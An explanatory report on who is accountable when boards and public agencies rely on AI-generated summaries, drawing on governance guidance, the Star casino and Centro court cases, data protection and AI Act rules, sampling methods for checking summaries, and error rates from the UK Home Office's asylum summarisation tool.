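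The presenting executive usually wants the board to say yes. Someone who has worked on the supplier deal for eight months is a poor judge of whether a cancellation clause deserves one of the 40 places in the summary. The chair has no such stake, but she can't tell from two pages what the other 718 contain. Finding an omission and getting it fixed takes someone who knows the file, has days to spend on it and can hold the paper back. In the supplier case, that might be a finance manager from outside the deal team. The company secretary is a less obvious choice because, although she can send back an unclear paper, she may not know enough about supply contracts to notice a missing clause.

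The main objection is that naming two people lets each blame the other. The chair can say the summary was wrong, and the summary owner can say the chair should have asked. This is a danger when two people answer for the same thing. At Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, which sets AI policy for federal departments, every computer system has an owner and every AI use has an executive sponsor. The two are "together responsible" for making sure any AI is safe. If a tool fails there, each could plausibly have expected the other to be watching it.

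The solution is to give the two people different questions. The summary owner answers for whether the summary misstates or omits anything material in the source file. The chair answers for whether buying the supplier was a reasonable choice, given what she knew and could have found out. This includes the decision to rely on the summary. When the customer leaves, the summary owner has to explain the missing clause, and the chair has to explain why she bought a company without asking about its largest contract. A bad answer from one doesn't excuse the other. Dotto's good practices for boards include a similar principle, that delegating work does not dilute a director's duty to the company.

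The word "material" is still open to dispute, because the summary owner could fairly say that nobody told him cancellation terms mattered. The chair can prevent most such disputes by writing down what would change her mind before anyone makes the summary. "Anything that could cost the supplier a tenth of its revenue" would have covered a customer worth 38%. A risk that neither of them thought of still has no clear owner, and the summary owner's objection remains fair in that case.

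A second owner also takes up days of somebody's time, so it makes little sense for a packaging order. None of the guidance from directors' and governance institutes cites a trial comparing one owner with two. The argument for a separate summary owner is that the two jobs need different knowledge, and an organisation could reasonably try it on a few high-tier decisions first.

### What the institutes advise

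AICD's *Insights snapshot* (2026) lists six red flags for boards:

- Directors or staff analyse board packs with public AI tools.
- Directors rely on an AI summary of the board papers without reading the papers.
- Directors use AI to do management's job or to undercut it.
- The board uses AI to dig out basic information that management should have put in the pack.
- Nobody checks AI output, for example when software writes the minutes.
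- Nothing limits how much company information directors can reach through the company's own AI tools.

AICD also wants the organisation's register of AI uses to include the board's own use, which is easy to forget when the IT department owns the register.

Directors are firmly warned not to use AI summaries "as a substitute for their own review and interrogation of board papers". That is hard to follow with only four hours for 220 pages. In the Chartered Governance Institute UK & Ireland's research, 63% of respondents were not confident that the board pack had been fully read. The institute is more lenient, and accepts that a director may use an AI summary to decide what to read first, as long as she doesn't rely on it alone.

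Both sets of advice mostly concern a director who condenses a paper that management wrote. In the supplier case, the paper is itself the product of an AI summary. A committee member could read every word of it, do nothing that AICD flags, and never learn of the clause. The Chartered Governance Institute's rules are more relevant here because they call for a person to review every AI output before it reaches the board and for management to disclose where it used AI. With a note reading "AI condensed the 720-page source file; two people checked the result", the committee would at least know how the paper was produced.

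### What governments require

Australia now requires most federal departments and agencies to name an "accountable use case owner" for each AI use within the scope of the Digital Transformation Agency's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025), and to enter that person in a register. The policy took effect on December 15, 2025, and they have twelve months, until December 15, 2026, to do this, as set out in the Digital Transformation Agency's *Strategy and oversight*. The earlier rules, in its *Standard for accountable officials*, required each agency to name an official responsible for carrying out the AI policy, but did not make that person responsible for individual uses.

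According to the Digital Transformation Agency, the scope includes any AI that will "materially influence administrative decisions" affecting people. An AI summary would presumably qualify if an official relied on it to refuse a grant. Grammar checkers and AI-assisted web searches generally don't qualify.

The owner has to assess the effects of the AI use, monitor that use and reassess its effects when necessary. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for accountability* also lists what the register must hold, including the owner's name and email address and the risk rating before and after controls. Agencies send the register to the Digital Transformation Agency every six months. These requirements should make an agency much less likely to find out only after something has gone wrong that nobody was in charge of the tool.

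The standard has two weak points. First, it lets agencies split an owner's accountability between roles, for instance between a business team and a technology team, and recommends that they consider doing so. Unless the agency spells out who answers for what, two people could again end up answering for the same thing. Second, it lets an agency treat a general tool such as Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant built into office software, as one large use managed at the level of its riskiest task, instead of registering each use separately with its own owner. A single owner for Copilot would nominally answer for every team's summaries without knowing whether any of them had left something out.

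Even a well-run register lists an owner for each AI use, but not for each decision. The person who owns "summarising grant applications" may never have seen a particular application that an official refused. The department still needs someone accountable for that refusal.

New Zealand relies more on general principles. The government's *Public Service Artificial Intelligence Framework* calls for oversight by "accountable humans with appropriate authority and capability at every stage". The government guidance page *Accountability, responsibility and GenAI* gives the example of an official who uses AI to condense a long public document for a government website. She tells her manager, asks a colleague to review the summary, and publishes it only after checking that it is accurate and that no key context is missing. These are good habits, but the example doesn't establish whether she, her manager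 or the colleague is accountable for an omission. *The next phase of public sector AI*, from New Zealand's Institute of Directors, proposes that larger agencies publish a register by the end of 2026, with a senior owner and a risk tier for each AI system.

### Unapproved tools

All of this assumes that the organisation knows which summary people read. If a committee member pastes the supplier paper into a chatbot on her own phone and votes based on the five bullet points it returns, she is relying on a summary that has no owner and that nobody has checked.

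This seems to be fairly common. In Dotto's survey, 49 of 73 respondents said that people in their organisation used public AI tools without authorisation at least occasionally. Corporate Board Member reports that 49% of directors had heard of board members using public tools for board work, yet 96% knew of no case where board materials had been put into an outside tool. Those board members may have only looked up technical terms, or they may not have mentioned their other uses. Davis told Bolton that directors who admit to using AI soon become defensive as others at the table judge them.

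The immediate dangers are leaks and the loss of legal privilege, which protects confidential exchanges with lawyers. Valeska Bloch, a partner at the law firm Allens, told Bolton that unauthorised use was the most common AI mistake she saw directors make. She added that companies don't always give directors a licence for a secure tool or tell them what they may do. Even an approved tool can expose board papers to employees if nobody sets the access rights properly.

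A third of the public companies in Deloitte's survey had no specific measures against unapproved tools. Forty-two percent had technical controls, such as blocking downloads from the board's document portal, and only 6% monitored company devices or accounts. Larger companies were more likely than mid-sized ones to have no measures (41% against 29%), though these groups had just 34 and 24 respondents. Blocking downloads is worth doing, but directors can still photograph the page.

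Telstra, an Australian telecoms company, tried supplying a better tool by launching an AI agent for its board in February 2026. Its company secretary, Craig Emery, told Bolton that directors had not used AI in their work for the company before then. Every director had to complete training on responsible AI, including how to evaluate AI output critically, before getting access. Telstra had already made training a condition of staff access to Copilot, and Human Technology Institute's *Lighthouse Case Study* (2026) reports over 18,000 training completions after that change. Completions are a weak measure of skill, however. In Dotto's survey, respondents gave their AI training an average of 2.4 out of 5 for preparing them to challenge AI output and use it in governance.

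Directors can ask the agent to summarise past papers on a topic, find earlier resolutions, or check whether current papers deal with something the board asked for. The agent gives no advice and makes no decisions, according to Telstra's *What happens when the Board asks AI for help?*. It runs inside the company's systems and is not connected to public language models. The chair tested it by asking what the company secretary wears to mow his lawn, and it declined to speculate. Telstra says it also tested the agent extensively for fabrications, but these accounts give no error rates.

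A smaller organisation may not be able to spend several months building such a tool. AICD's *How AI 'board members' can change the pace of your meetings* (2026) describes how the Real Estate Institute of New South Wales pays a monthly fee for an adviser that runs on ChatGPT. The institute deletes any board papers from it. Deletion protects confidentiality, but it also removes evidence of what the board relied on, unless the institute keeps a copy of the answers elsewhere.

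Approved tools can still produce answers that conflict with management's papers. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance article recommends naming someone in management to whom directors can bring such conflicts, ideally before the meeting, and setting rules for when to involve the chair. Only 8% of the public companies in Deloitte's survey had a designated contact for directors' questions about AI.

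Telstra's agent would probably produce few conflicts of this kind, because it searches only material that the board has already received, public reports and company policies. Emery told AICD that Telstra deliberately left out management's wider files. This keeps directors out of management's work and limits what can leak. But if the supplier paper came to such a board without the cancellation clause, a director could not find the clause through the agent and would have to ask a person for the contract.

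## What the law expects of the person who signs

A director who never asks for the customer contract has not necessarily broken the law. Courts let directors rely on what other people tell them, within limits, and those limits largely determine whether a two-page AI summary protects the person who signs. The closest precedent so far is an Australian case about a casino, which did not involve AI.

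### The Star casino case

In March 2026 Justice Michael Lee of Australia's Federal Court decided *ASIC v Bekier*. ASIC, the country's corporate regulator, had sued eleven former executives and directors of Star Entertainment, a listed casino company, under section 180(1) of the Corporations Act. That section requires directors and officers to act with the care and diligence of a reasonable person in their position.

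Suncity was Star's largest junket, a business that brings wealthy gamblers to a casino. Its turnover at Star reached about A$5.9 billion in the 2019 financial year, according to ASIC's *Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment senior executives breached duties* (2026). Suncity had its own gaming room, Salon 95, and reports linked Suncity to crime. Star also let customers fund gambling with China UnionPay bank cards, which the card company prohibited. Customers obtained over A$900 million with these cards between 2013 and 2019. When Star's bank asked it to confirm that this was not happening, Star sent the bank a misleading email.

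Lee found that the chief executive, Matthias Bekier, had mishandled a report by the accounting firm KPMG on Star's money-laundering controls, had failed to manage the risks in Salon 95, and had not properly raised the card problem with the board. Bekier won on two other allegations, about credit for junkets and about a business associate. Lee also found that the general counsel, Paula Martin, had failed to warn the board about Suncity and the cards, and had helped to mislead the bank.

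Martin, who was also company secretary, argued that this job was only administrative. Seah and Marazita explain in *ASIC v Bekier (Liability Judgment)* that Lee judged her on all her responsibilities together, so she could not ignore in one role what she had learned in the other. This is probably relevant to company secretaries who put together board packs.

Lee dismissed the case against all seven non-executive directors. Directors may rely on management without checking, unless they know, or with ordinary care should know, something that makes the reliance unsafe. Star's executives had told these directors too little to make a prudent person suspicious. ASIC had argued both that the executives kept the board in the dark and that the directors should have seen the danger from what they were sent. Lee criticised the tension between these claims. A&O Shearman's *ASIC v Bekier* says that ASIC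 could not reconcile the executives' poor disclosure with what it claimed the directors should have known. ASIC did not appeal.

In Lee (2026), *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Bekier (Penalty Judgment)*, the judge wrote that clearing the directors "did not involve any endorsement" of how the board had governed. He added that the evidence did not generally show vigilant directors with enquiring minds, and stressed that he had dismissed the claims on the case ASIC had chosen to plead.

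The four executives fared worse. Gregory Hawkins and Harry Theodore admitted breaches and agreed on penalties with ASIC, and the court imposed those penalties in 2025. AICD's *Star Entertainment Group* reports that Lee dealt with the other two in June 2026 and also ordered them to pay 45% of ASIC's costs.

| Executive | Role at Star | Penalty | Ban from managing companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matthias Bekier | Chief executive | A$700,000 | 6 years |
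| Paula Martin | General counsel and company secretary | A$400,000 | 7 years |
| Gregory Hawkins | Chief casino officer | A$180,000 | 18 months |
| Harry Theodore | Chief financial officer | A$60,000 | 9 months |

ASIC had suggested a higher penalty for Martin, but Lee thought one that high would be "objectively irrational", according to Neilson in *Star's senior lawyer fails to explain away misconduct, court finds*.

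Liability at Star therefore fell on the people who controlled what the board learned. In the supplier example, that would be the manager who prepared the decision paper, more than the committee chair. But Bekier and Martin knew about the problems and did not raise them properly, whereas the manager may never have seen the cancellation clause. She could still be liable, because the test in section 180(1) is what a reasonable person would have done, and a court might well think it careless to send the committee an unchecked summary of 720 pages.

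### What Lee said about board packs and AI

The Star directors complained that important facts were buried in enormous board packs. They said it was unreasonable to expect them to read hundreds of pages before each meeting, especially when critical papers arrived minutes beforehand (Sharry, Hanson and colleagues, 2026, *The role of AI in corporate governance*).

Lee had some sympathy with the complaint about overload. AICD's *AI and board reporting* quotes his comparison of the modern board pack to "an electronic publishing project", with summaries on top of summaries and annexures underneath. Directors read what looks central, skim the rest, and assume that someone would have flagged anything alarming. The pack also protects its authors, who can say afterwards that the board was told. But Lee rejected overload as an excuse, because a board can control what it receives.

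Lee then addressed AI in paragraph 394 of the judgment, writing that any use of it "should be controlled and transparent" and that boards should adopt formal policies instead of tacitly allowing "shadow" use. He added that ethical reasoning and judgement rest with directors, who are also responsible for how AI changes the way they receive and analyse material. Andrew Bell, Chief Justice of New South Wales, quotes the paragraph in *Corporate Responsibility and Directors' Duties in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Bell, 2026).

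The other passage is less reliably sourced. Shadow AI Watch (2026), an unsigned website, places the main discussion at paragraphs 390 to 396 and quotes a further statement, which it places at paragraph 1956. According to the site, Lee saw nothing inherently wrong with AI assistance but feared "a quiet normalisation of private reliance" on AI summaries. He wanted both managers and directors to be open about how they condense information, and he described the duty as personal and requiring informed human judgement. In *AI governance*, an article for directors, the lawyer Lumsden quotes part of the same warning, which makes the wording more credible.

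Lee did not need these remarks to decide the case, so they are what lawyers call obiter, and other judges are free to depart from them. The breaches date from years before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so the directors could not have used a chatbot of that kind to summarise their packs. Bell endorsed the passage he quoted, but he did so in a lecture, which is not binding either.

Law firms have drawn rather different advice from the same remarks. Sharry and colleagues call AI a valuable tool for managing overload, provided that directors still analyse the papers themselves. Maddocks' *The unread board pack* (2026) concludes that directors still have "no clear pathway" for using AI in their duties. It also reports Lee as saying that management must give directors information they can digest without an AI summary. A director who reads the pack and then asks an AI tool what she missed should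 be fairly safe on either view, but there is little support for reading only the summary.

### Centro and the duty to read

Lee drew the answer to the overload argument from an earlier case, *ASIC v Healey* (2011), usually called Centro after the shopping-centre group involved. Centro's directors had approved annual accounts that left out large guarantees and listed as long-term well over A$1 billion of debt that was due within a year. Management and the auditors had missed the errors, and the directors said they had relied on both.

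Justice John Middleton found the directors, including the non-executives, in breach. Bell quotes his central statement that a director must take "a diligent and intelligent interest" in the available information, understand it, and apply an enquiring mind. Directors don't need infinite knowledge and can leave the preparation of accounts to others, but approving the accounts was their own job, so they had to read and understand them. The consequences were much milder than at Star. The court fined the former chief executive A$30,000, banned the former finance chief for two years, and imposed no penalty on the non-executives.

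Centro's non-executive directors lost and Star's won largely because of the information they had. The Centro directors knew enough about the group's debts to notice the mistake in the accounts they were approving, whereas the papers at Star did not reveal enough to make a careful reader suspicious.

When a committee decides on an AI summary, a cautious lawyer might conclude from this that a director is safer receiving less paper, though presumably neither judge intended that. If the chair has all 720 pages but reads only the two-page summary, a court could say that the clause on page 412 was available to her and that volume is no excuse. If management sends her only the summary, her position looks more like that of Star's directors.

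That safety has limits, because Lee also held that non-executives cannot let management's advice replace their own attention to an important matter that belongs to the board. Buying a company for two years' profit is surely such a matter. A chair who knows that software condensed the file and that nobody checked the result may already know enough to make a prudent director ask questions. The courts in Star and Centro did not have to decide this point, but it would be a natural extension of the existing test.

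### Whether an AI summary counts as a report

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware. Section 141(e) of the state's corporation law fully protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records, or on information, opinions, reports or statements presented by its officers, employees or board committees. It also protects directors who rely in good faith on outside advisers, if the director reasonably believes the matter is within the advisers' expertise and if the company chose them with reasonable care.

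The Delaware Supreme Court set a minimum standard for such reports in *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985). The directors of Trans Union, a railcar leasing company, approved its sale after a two-hour meeting. They had heard a 20-minute talk by the chief executive and had not read the merger agreement. The court held that the talk did not qualify as a report, mainly because the chief executive knew too little about the deal. It said the law protects directors who rely on a report in good faith, but not those who rely on it blindly.

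A manager who presents an AI summary without knowing what it left out is in a similar position. But if she has checked the summary and can answer questions about it, it is in substance an employee's report, and it should not matter much that software drafted it. A summary that a director generates herself with a chatbot fits the section poorly, because nobody presented it to the company. She would have a weak argument that the software vendor is an outside expert, because the vendor sold the company a tool and has given no opinion on the supplier.

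Even a proper report does not always protect a director. In *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), the same court listed ways to defeat a director's claim of reliance on an expert. One is to show that the board overlooked an issue so obvious that ignoring it was grossly negligent whatever the expert said. The need to ask about the largest customer before buying a company is arguably that obvious. Still, Delaware directors face less legal risk than Australian ones, because the usual standard for a breach of care is gross negligence, and since 1986 companies have been able to adopt charter terms that spare directors from paying damages for carelessness.

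Australia's equivalent, section 189, presumes that a director's reliance on information was reasonable if the information came from an employee, professional adviser, fellow director or committee, and the director relied on it in good faith after assessing it independently. Bell reads this as requiring a person to have given or prepared the information. That person may use AI, but the director's belief in their competence may have to cover their use of AI. He also doubts that a director can independently assess AI advice whose data and reasoning she cannot inspect. That doubt applies less to a summary than to a recommendation, because the director can compare a summary with its source.

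| How the summary reaches the director | Section 141(e), Delaware | Section 189, Australia |
|---|---|---|
| A manager checks it and presents it as her own work | Probably a report | Probably covered, if the director also assesses it independently |
| A manager passes it on unchecked | Doubtful after *Van Gorkom* | Doubtful, since the manager's competence is in question |
| The director makes it herself with a chatbot | Probably not a report | Probably not covered |

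These are readings of the statutes, and courts have not yet tested them on AI summaries. Nyasulu and Olivier (2025), in *Directors and AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, reach a similar view of South African law. An AI system has no legal personality there, so directors cannot delegate to it or claim statutory protection for relying on its advice. They may use it as a tool if they take reasonable steps to make sure its output is accurate.

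Bell and the Chartered Governance Institute UK & Ireland both suggest that management disclose its use of AI in board papers. Bell also suggests that management explain how it obtained and verified the output, and whether it considers the output reliable.

A director without a protected report may still have a defence under the business judgment rule, which stops courts from second-guessing honest business decisions. The Australian version requires a director to act in good faith for a proper purpose, to have no material personal interest, to inform herself as far as she reasonably believes appropriate, and to believe rationally that the decision serves the company. She must have reasoned about the decision herself, though her reasoning need not be convincing. Bell thinks it "extremely doubtful" that a director who simply adopts an AI recommendation could use the defence. Montagnani and Passador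 (2026) see a wider problem, because the rule assumes that boards use human judgement, and algorithms now shape much of what they decide.

The chair in the supplier example would probably pass the rationality test, because she read the summary and thought the price was good. She is more open to challenge on whether she could reasonably believe that two pages were enough to inform her.

### Whether directors may have to use AI

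Some scholars argue that the duty to be informed could eventually require directors to use AI. Patrick O'Malley, whom Bell quotes, reasons that courts expect a board to have more information as more becomes available, and that they may come to ask whether directors used every AI tool that would have helped. Florian Möslein, whom Bell also cites, thinks the duty could grow into a duty to obtain AI predictions. *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) is an American precedent for this kind of change. The court held the owner of two tugboats liable for cargo lost in a storm because the boats had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most tugs had none either.

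Bell considers a duty to consult the whole "universe" of digital information too prescriptive. Boards often decide under time pressure and must judge whether they have enough reliable information. Courts have also been reluctant to tell directors how much information to gather. A Delaware judge wrote in 1989 that deciding how much to gather is itself a business judgement. If Lee is right that directors should receive packs they can digest without AI, it is hard to see how they could breach their duties by not using AI.

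The disagreement narrows if searching is separated from summarising. Software can search 720 pages for change-of-control clauses in a few minutes and point to page 412, where a person can read the text. A buyer who skips this search may find it increasingly hard to claim that she informed herself. The case for making directors use an AI summary is much weaker, because the summary may be wrong. Bell suggests something closer to a search, which is that directors who face large volumes of data could usefully ask whether they have consulted AI to "support, check, or validate" their own view. Maddocks notes that there are currently no specific legal rules on the subject.

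### When a signature does not make a decision human

Directors owe their duties to the company, so those duties do little for a job applicant whom a manager rejects after reading an AI summary of her letter. Applicants have to turn to other laws, mainly data protection law. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company might think it can avoid the article by having somebody sign the decision.

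The EU Court of Justice made that harder in December 2023, in case C-634/21. A German woman had been refused a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, supplied a score predicting whether she would repay. SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms and treated the weights it used as a trade secret. It argued that it only produced a number and that the lender made the decision.

The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, even if a person takes the final step. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal in almost every instance. If the score had counted only as preparation, the agency would have had no duty to explain it, and the lender could not have done so because it does not know how the agency calculated it.

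The ruling concerned a score, and an AI summary is not obviously equivalent to one. A neutral account of an applicant's work history probably falls outside the ruling. A summary that ends with "weak candidate, do not interview" looks much closer to a score, especially if the personnel manager follows it 298 times out of 300. Her override rate could then become evidence in court. If the summary counts as the decision, Article 22 prohibits it unless it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Similar questions arise in lawsuits alleging that American health insurers let software drive refusals of care.

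Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 sets a related test. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone applying the test must consider how far profiling produced the result. British law is otherwise more permissive than the EU's. It generally allows significant automated decisions if the organisation tells people about them and lets them respond, contest the decision and obtain human intervention, though the rules are tighter for sensitive data. British courts may consider the SCHUFA ruling but don't have to follow it.

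The Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, explains meaningful involvement in its guidance on AI, which it first wrote for the older rule. Reviewers should actively check the system's recommendation and have the authority and competence to go against it. They should weigh it against all available input data and consider other relevant factors. A personnel manager who sees only summaries will struggle to do this, because the input data is the applicants' letters. Reading the letters in doubtful cases would help, but a case may never seem doubtful if the summary looks fine.

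Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These rules require that a reviewer be able to disagree with the system, but they do not guarantee that she will disagree when she should.

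Many AI summaries will fall outside Article 14. The high-risk list includes hiring, credit scoring and access to public benefits, but not the purchase of a supplier. Even for listed uses, the Act exempts some systems that only prepare for a human assessment and pose no significant risk, unless they profile people. A vendor could plausibly claim that exemption for a tool that summarises application letters, but a tool that also ranks the applicants would probably not qualify. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery and medical devices.

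### Named managers in finance

Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in 2016, requires financial firms to record each senior manager's responsibilities in a document sent to the regulator. If a firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can act against that manager personally, but it must prove that the manager failed to take the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take. The regime has no separate role for AI, so a manager who is responsible for lending is also responsible for the AI summaries the lending staff use.

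The case of Carlos Abarca suggests what reasonable steps might mean for someone who relies on a summary. Abarca was chief information officer of TSB, a bank whose move to a new computer system in 2018 locked many customers out of their accounts. The Prudential Regulation Authority fined him £81,620 in 2023. He had relied on the supplier's assurances that it was ready, without making sure that TSB had tested them properly. The case did not involve AI, but a manager who accepts an AI summary of a supplier's readiness report could make much the same mistake.

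Naming a manager in advance avoids one difficulty in the Star case, where Martin could dispute which responsibilities belonged to which of her jobs, but it does not settle how much checking is enough. A lending manager whose staff read 5,000 AI summaries a month cannot check them all, so the regulator would have to judge whether she had checked a large enough sample and acted on what she found. To check enough of them, she needs summaries whose claims someone can trace to the source without rereading the whole file.

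## Making a summary that can be checked

A reviewer can check a claim quickly only if she knows where it came from. If the supplier summary reads "all five plants are fully insured" and gives no page number, she has to search 720 pages for the policy. At ten minutes a claim, checking all 40 claims would take nearly seven hours. With the page number and original sentence beside each claim, it might take three minutes a claim, or two hours in total, and a busy company might set aside that much time.

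### What to ask for

The summary owner could set five requirements for any summary that feeds a high-tier decision.

| Requirement | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Each claim comes with a page number and the sentence behind it | Invented facts, and claims broader than their source | A longer document, and time to repair bad links |
| Facts, inferences and recommendations have separate headings | Readers mistaking an opinion for a finding | Some arguments about which is which |
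| Doubts and disagreements stay in, with the names of the people who held them | "Probably" becoming "will" | Space, and a less tidy text |
| A list shows what the summary leaves out | Unread documents passing for read ones | An hour or so comparing indexes |
| A record shows the system, the instruction and the version of each source | Errors that nobody can trace to a cause | Storage, and one more document that a court may ask for |

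Showing the original sentence beside each claim is more useful than giving its page number. A reviewer who sees "in the two plants we audited in March" next to "the supplier's defect rate is below 1%" can tell that the summary left out a qualification without opening the file. Ordinary software should copy the sentence from the file, because a language model may alter a quotation. An accurate quotation from a contract can still mislead if a later amendment overrides it, so a person still has to judge whether the quotation supports the claim.

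A summary should separate facts from inferences but keep both. Implications are inferences, and in the survey behind *Effective board reporting*, the Chartered Governance Institute's guide (Pantelides, 2026), 47% of respondents considered their board packs light on them. "The customer accounts for 38% of revenue" is a fact and "revenue is secure" is an inference. If they are labelled, the chair can use both and ask who made the inference. The summary should also keep any doubts that could change the decision, but not every "I think" from a site visit, which would make it too long.

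Software can produce much of the list of omissions. It can compare the seller's index with the loaded documents, which would show that the scanned lease wasn't loaded, and it can list every document that no claim links to. But it would count the customer's five-year contract as covered because the summary mentions it, even though the summary omits the cancellation clause. Asking the model what it left out may not help either, because it may well miss the clause again.

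A better defence is a set of fixed questions for every large contract, such as "Can the customer cancel if the supplier changes hands?" The summary must answer each one with a quotation or with "none found". A reviewer can check a "none found" against the contract, which makes omissions easier to catch. Pantelides similarly recommends question headings in board papers, because authors can put whatever they like under a heading like "background" but find a direct question harder to avoid. However, fixed questions cover only the risks that somebody thought of in advance.

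The record should include the finished summary as well as the instruction, because the same model can produce a different summary from the same instruction. It should also state which version of each source was used. If the seller uploads an amended contract on Tuesday, Monday's summary describes terms that no longer apply.

### What checking claims can find

Suppose each of the 40 claims has an independent 2% chance of being wrong. The chance that all 40 are right is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%, so about 55% of summaries would contain at least one error. In practice errors probably cluster, since a model that misreads one table may get four claims wrong at once. Fewer summaries would then contain errors, but those that did would contain more.

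If one of a summary's 40 claims is wrong, a reviewer who checks five at random has a 12.5% chance of finding it (5 ÷ 40). The table shows how that chance rises with more checks, at three minutes each.

| Claims checked | Finds a single wrong claim | Finds at least one of four wrong claims | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.5% | 43% | 15 minutes |
| 10 | 25% | 70% | 30 minutes |
| 20 | 50% | 95% | 1 hour |
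| 40 | 100% | 100% | 2 hours |

If five claims are checked and found correct, the probability that the other 35 contain an error is therefore still 51% (1 − 0.98³⁵), only slightly below the 55% before anyone checked. Small samples are more useful to the lending manager whose staff read 5,000 summaries a month. If she has five claims checked in each of 100 summaries, the 500 checks are enough to notice a rise in the error rate from 2% to 6%, but they can't show that the summary for any particular loan is free of errors.

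For the supplier purchase, two hours is very little time to spend, so someone should check all 40 claims. When time is short, the reviewer should start with the claims that could change the vote. If there are eight of those, she can check them all in 24 minutes, which is a much better use of her time than checking eight at random.

### Finding what is missing

Researchers who study search systems distinguish precision, the share of returned results that are correct, from recall, the share of correct results that are returned. If the source file contains 50 material facts and the summary accurately reports 40 of them and nothing else, its precision is 100% and its recall is 80%. Checking the summary's claims measures only precision. It can't reveal an omission, such as the missing clause on page 412, because each check starts from a claim in the summary.

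To find omissions, the reviewer has to start from the source file. She picks some pages, writes down anything material before reading the summary, and then checks whether the summary includes it. Reading 60 random pages at two minutes each takes two hours. If the cancellation clause is the only material omission, she has an 8% chance of finding it (60 ÷ 720). If 12 pages contain material omissions, she has about a 65% chance of finding at least one. Checking random pages is therefore a reasonable way to test whether summaries tend to be complete, but it is unlikely to find a single omitted clause.

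She can do much better by choosing pages deliberately. The chair has already written down that she wants to know about anything that could cost the supplier a tenth of its revenue, and the obvious place to look is the contracts with the largest customers. If those contracts fill 60 pages, she can read them all in the same two hours, including page 412. Reading another 15 pages at random would take half an hour and give her some chance of finding a risk where nobody expected one.

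It may also help to take more of the random pages from the middle and end of each document, since the older models that Alessa and colleagues tested slightly favoured the beginning. One of their more promising fixes was to split the text into three parts, summarise each in up to a third of the summary's total length, and join the results. The manager could do something similar with the supplier's documents, though equal shares would give a minor appendix as much space as the main customer contract.

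### The Home Office's asylum summaries

Some of the most detailed figures on AI summaries in practice come from British asylum cases. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, uses a tool called Asylum Case Summarisation to condense interview transcripts, which can exceed 50 pages. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes two eight-week pilots in 2024. The summaries went to 60 decision-makers in the first pilot and 45 in the second, and 15 worked without them in each. By their own logs, those with summaries reviewed a transcript 23 minutes (32%) faster, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72.

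Specialists read every summary before the decision-makers saw it, and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. The Home Office also had a sample of decisions reviewed for quality. The two groups had similar results, and the Home Office concluded that the tool had not affected decisions. But no one in the pilot worked from the removed summaries, so the finding applies only to AI summaries that a specialist has screened. The Home Office has not described any such screening since the roll-out.

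The Home Office also reports that 23% of users, probably six of the only 26 who answered the survey, were not fully confident in the summaries. Forty-two percent felt the summaries gave the right amount of information. The designers had left out references to the transcript to keep the pilot technically simple, and some users said they saved little time as a result.

In April 2026 an MP asked about the error rates of AI tools in asylum casework. Alex Norris, then the minister, replied with the pilot's figures of 9% and 23% (Norris, 2026, *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament). The tool went live for caseworkers a week later. In another answer, Norris stressed that decision-makers must read all the evidence before they decide. But Alsherif and Deen (2026) point out in *AI in Asylum Decisions* that decision-makers don't have to check the AI output against the original. A caseworker can therefore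 follow the rule without noticing that the summary differs from the transcript. If comparing them took five minutes, the tool would still save 18 minutes.

Specialists checked 203 summaries in the first four months. Of these, 139 passed and 45 (22%) failed, according to Illingworth (2026) in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*. Failed and flagged summaries go to a second review, where 30 of the 56 examined failed, or 15% of the original 203. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* quotes the Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation, as calling both rates significantly higher than the pilot's 9% failure rate.

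The rates don't show whether the tool got worse, because they come from different tests. In the pilot, missing information was enough to remove a summary. Since the roll-out, a summary fails if reviewers think it is no use for getting to know the case, or if it scores two or lower for factual consistency. Illingworth found that the marking form also has a score for relevance, which covers whether the most important facts are missing, but a bad relevance score cannot fail a summary. A summary that left out an applicant's arrest could therefore pass if it was otherwise accurate and helpful. The later test is more lenient about omissions and possibly stricter about usefulness.

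Open Rights Group complains in *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* that specialists checked just 0.3% of summaries. That figure relies on an estimate of 70,000 cases in four months, because the Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries it produced. If specialists chose the 203 summaries at random, they measured the failure rate to within about six percentage points, whether the total is 7,000 or 70,000. But the low percentage matters to the applicants whose summaries nobody checked. At failure rates of 15% to 22%, 70,000 summaries would include between 10,000 and 16,000 bad ones. Caseworkers sent seven reports to the error inbox in those four months, so they evidently report very few of the bad summaries.

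Applicants would be best at finding omissions, since they know what they said. Illingworth notes that they can correct the record of their interview, but the Home Office neither tells them about the AI summary nor lets them see it. According to a legal opinion commissioned by Open Rights Group, this may breach data protection law. Electronic Immigration Network quotes the opinion's point that the tools "create new text" for the decision-maker instead of just indexing the original. Letting applicants read their summaries would take time and often an interpreter. Applicants who don't speak English as a first language may need this most, because their interviews carry a higher risk of misinterpretation, according to Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026). For the supplier purchase, the manager could get a similar check by showing the summary to the lawyer who read the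 contracts.

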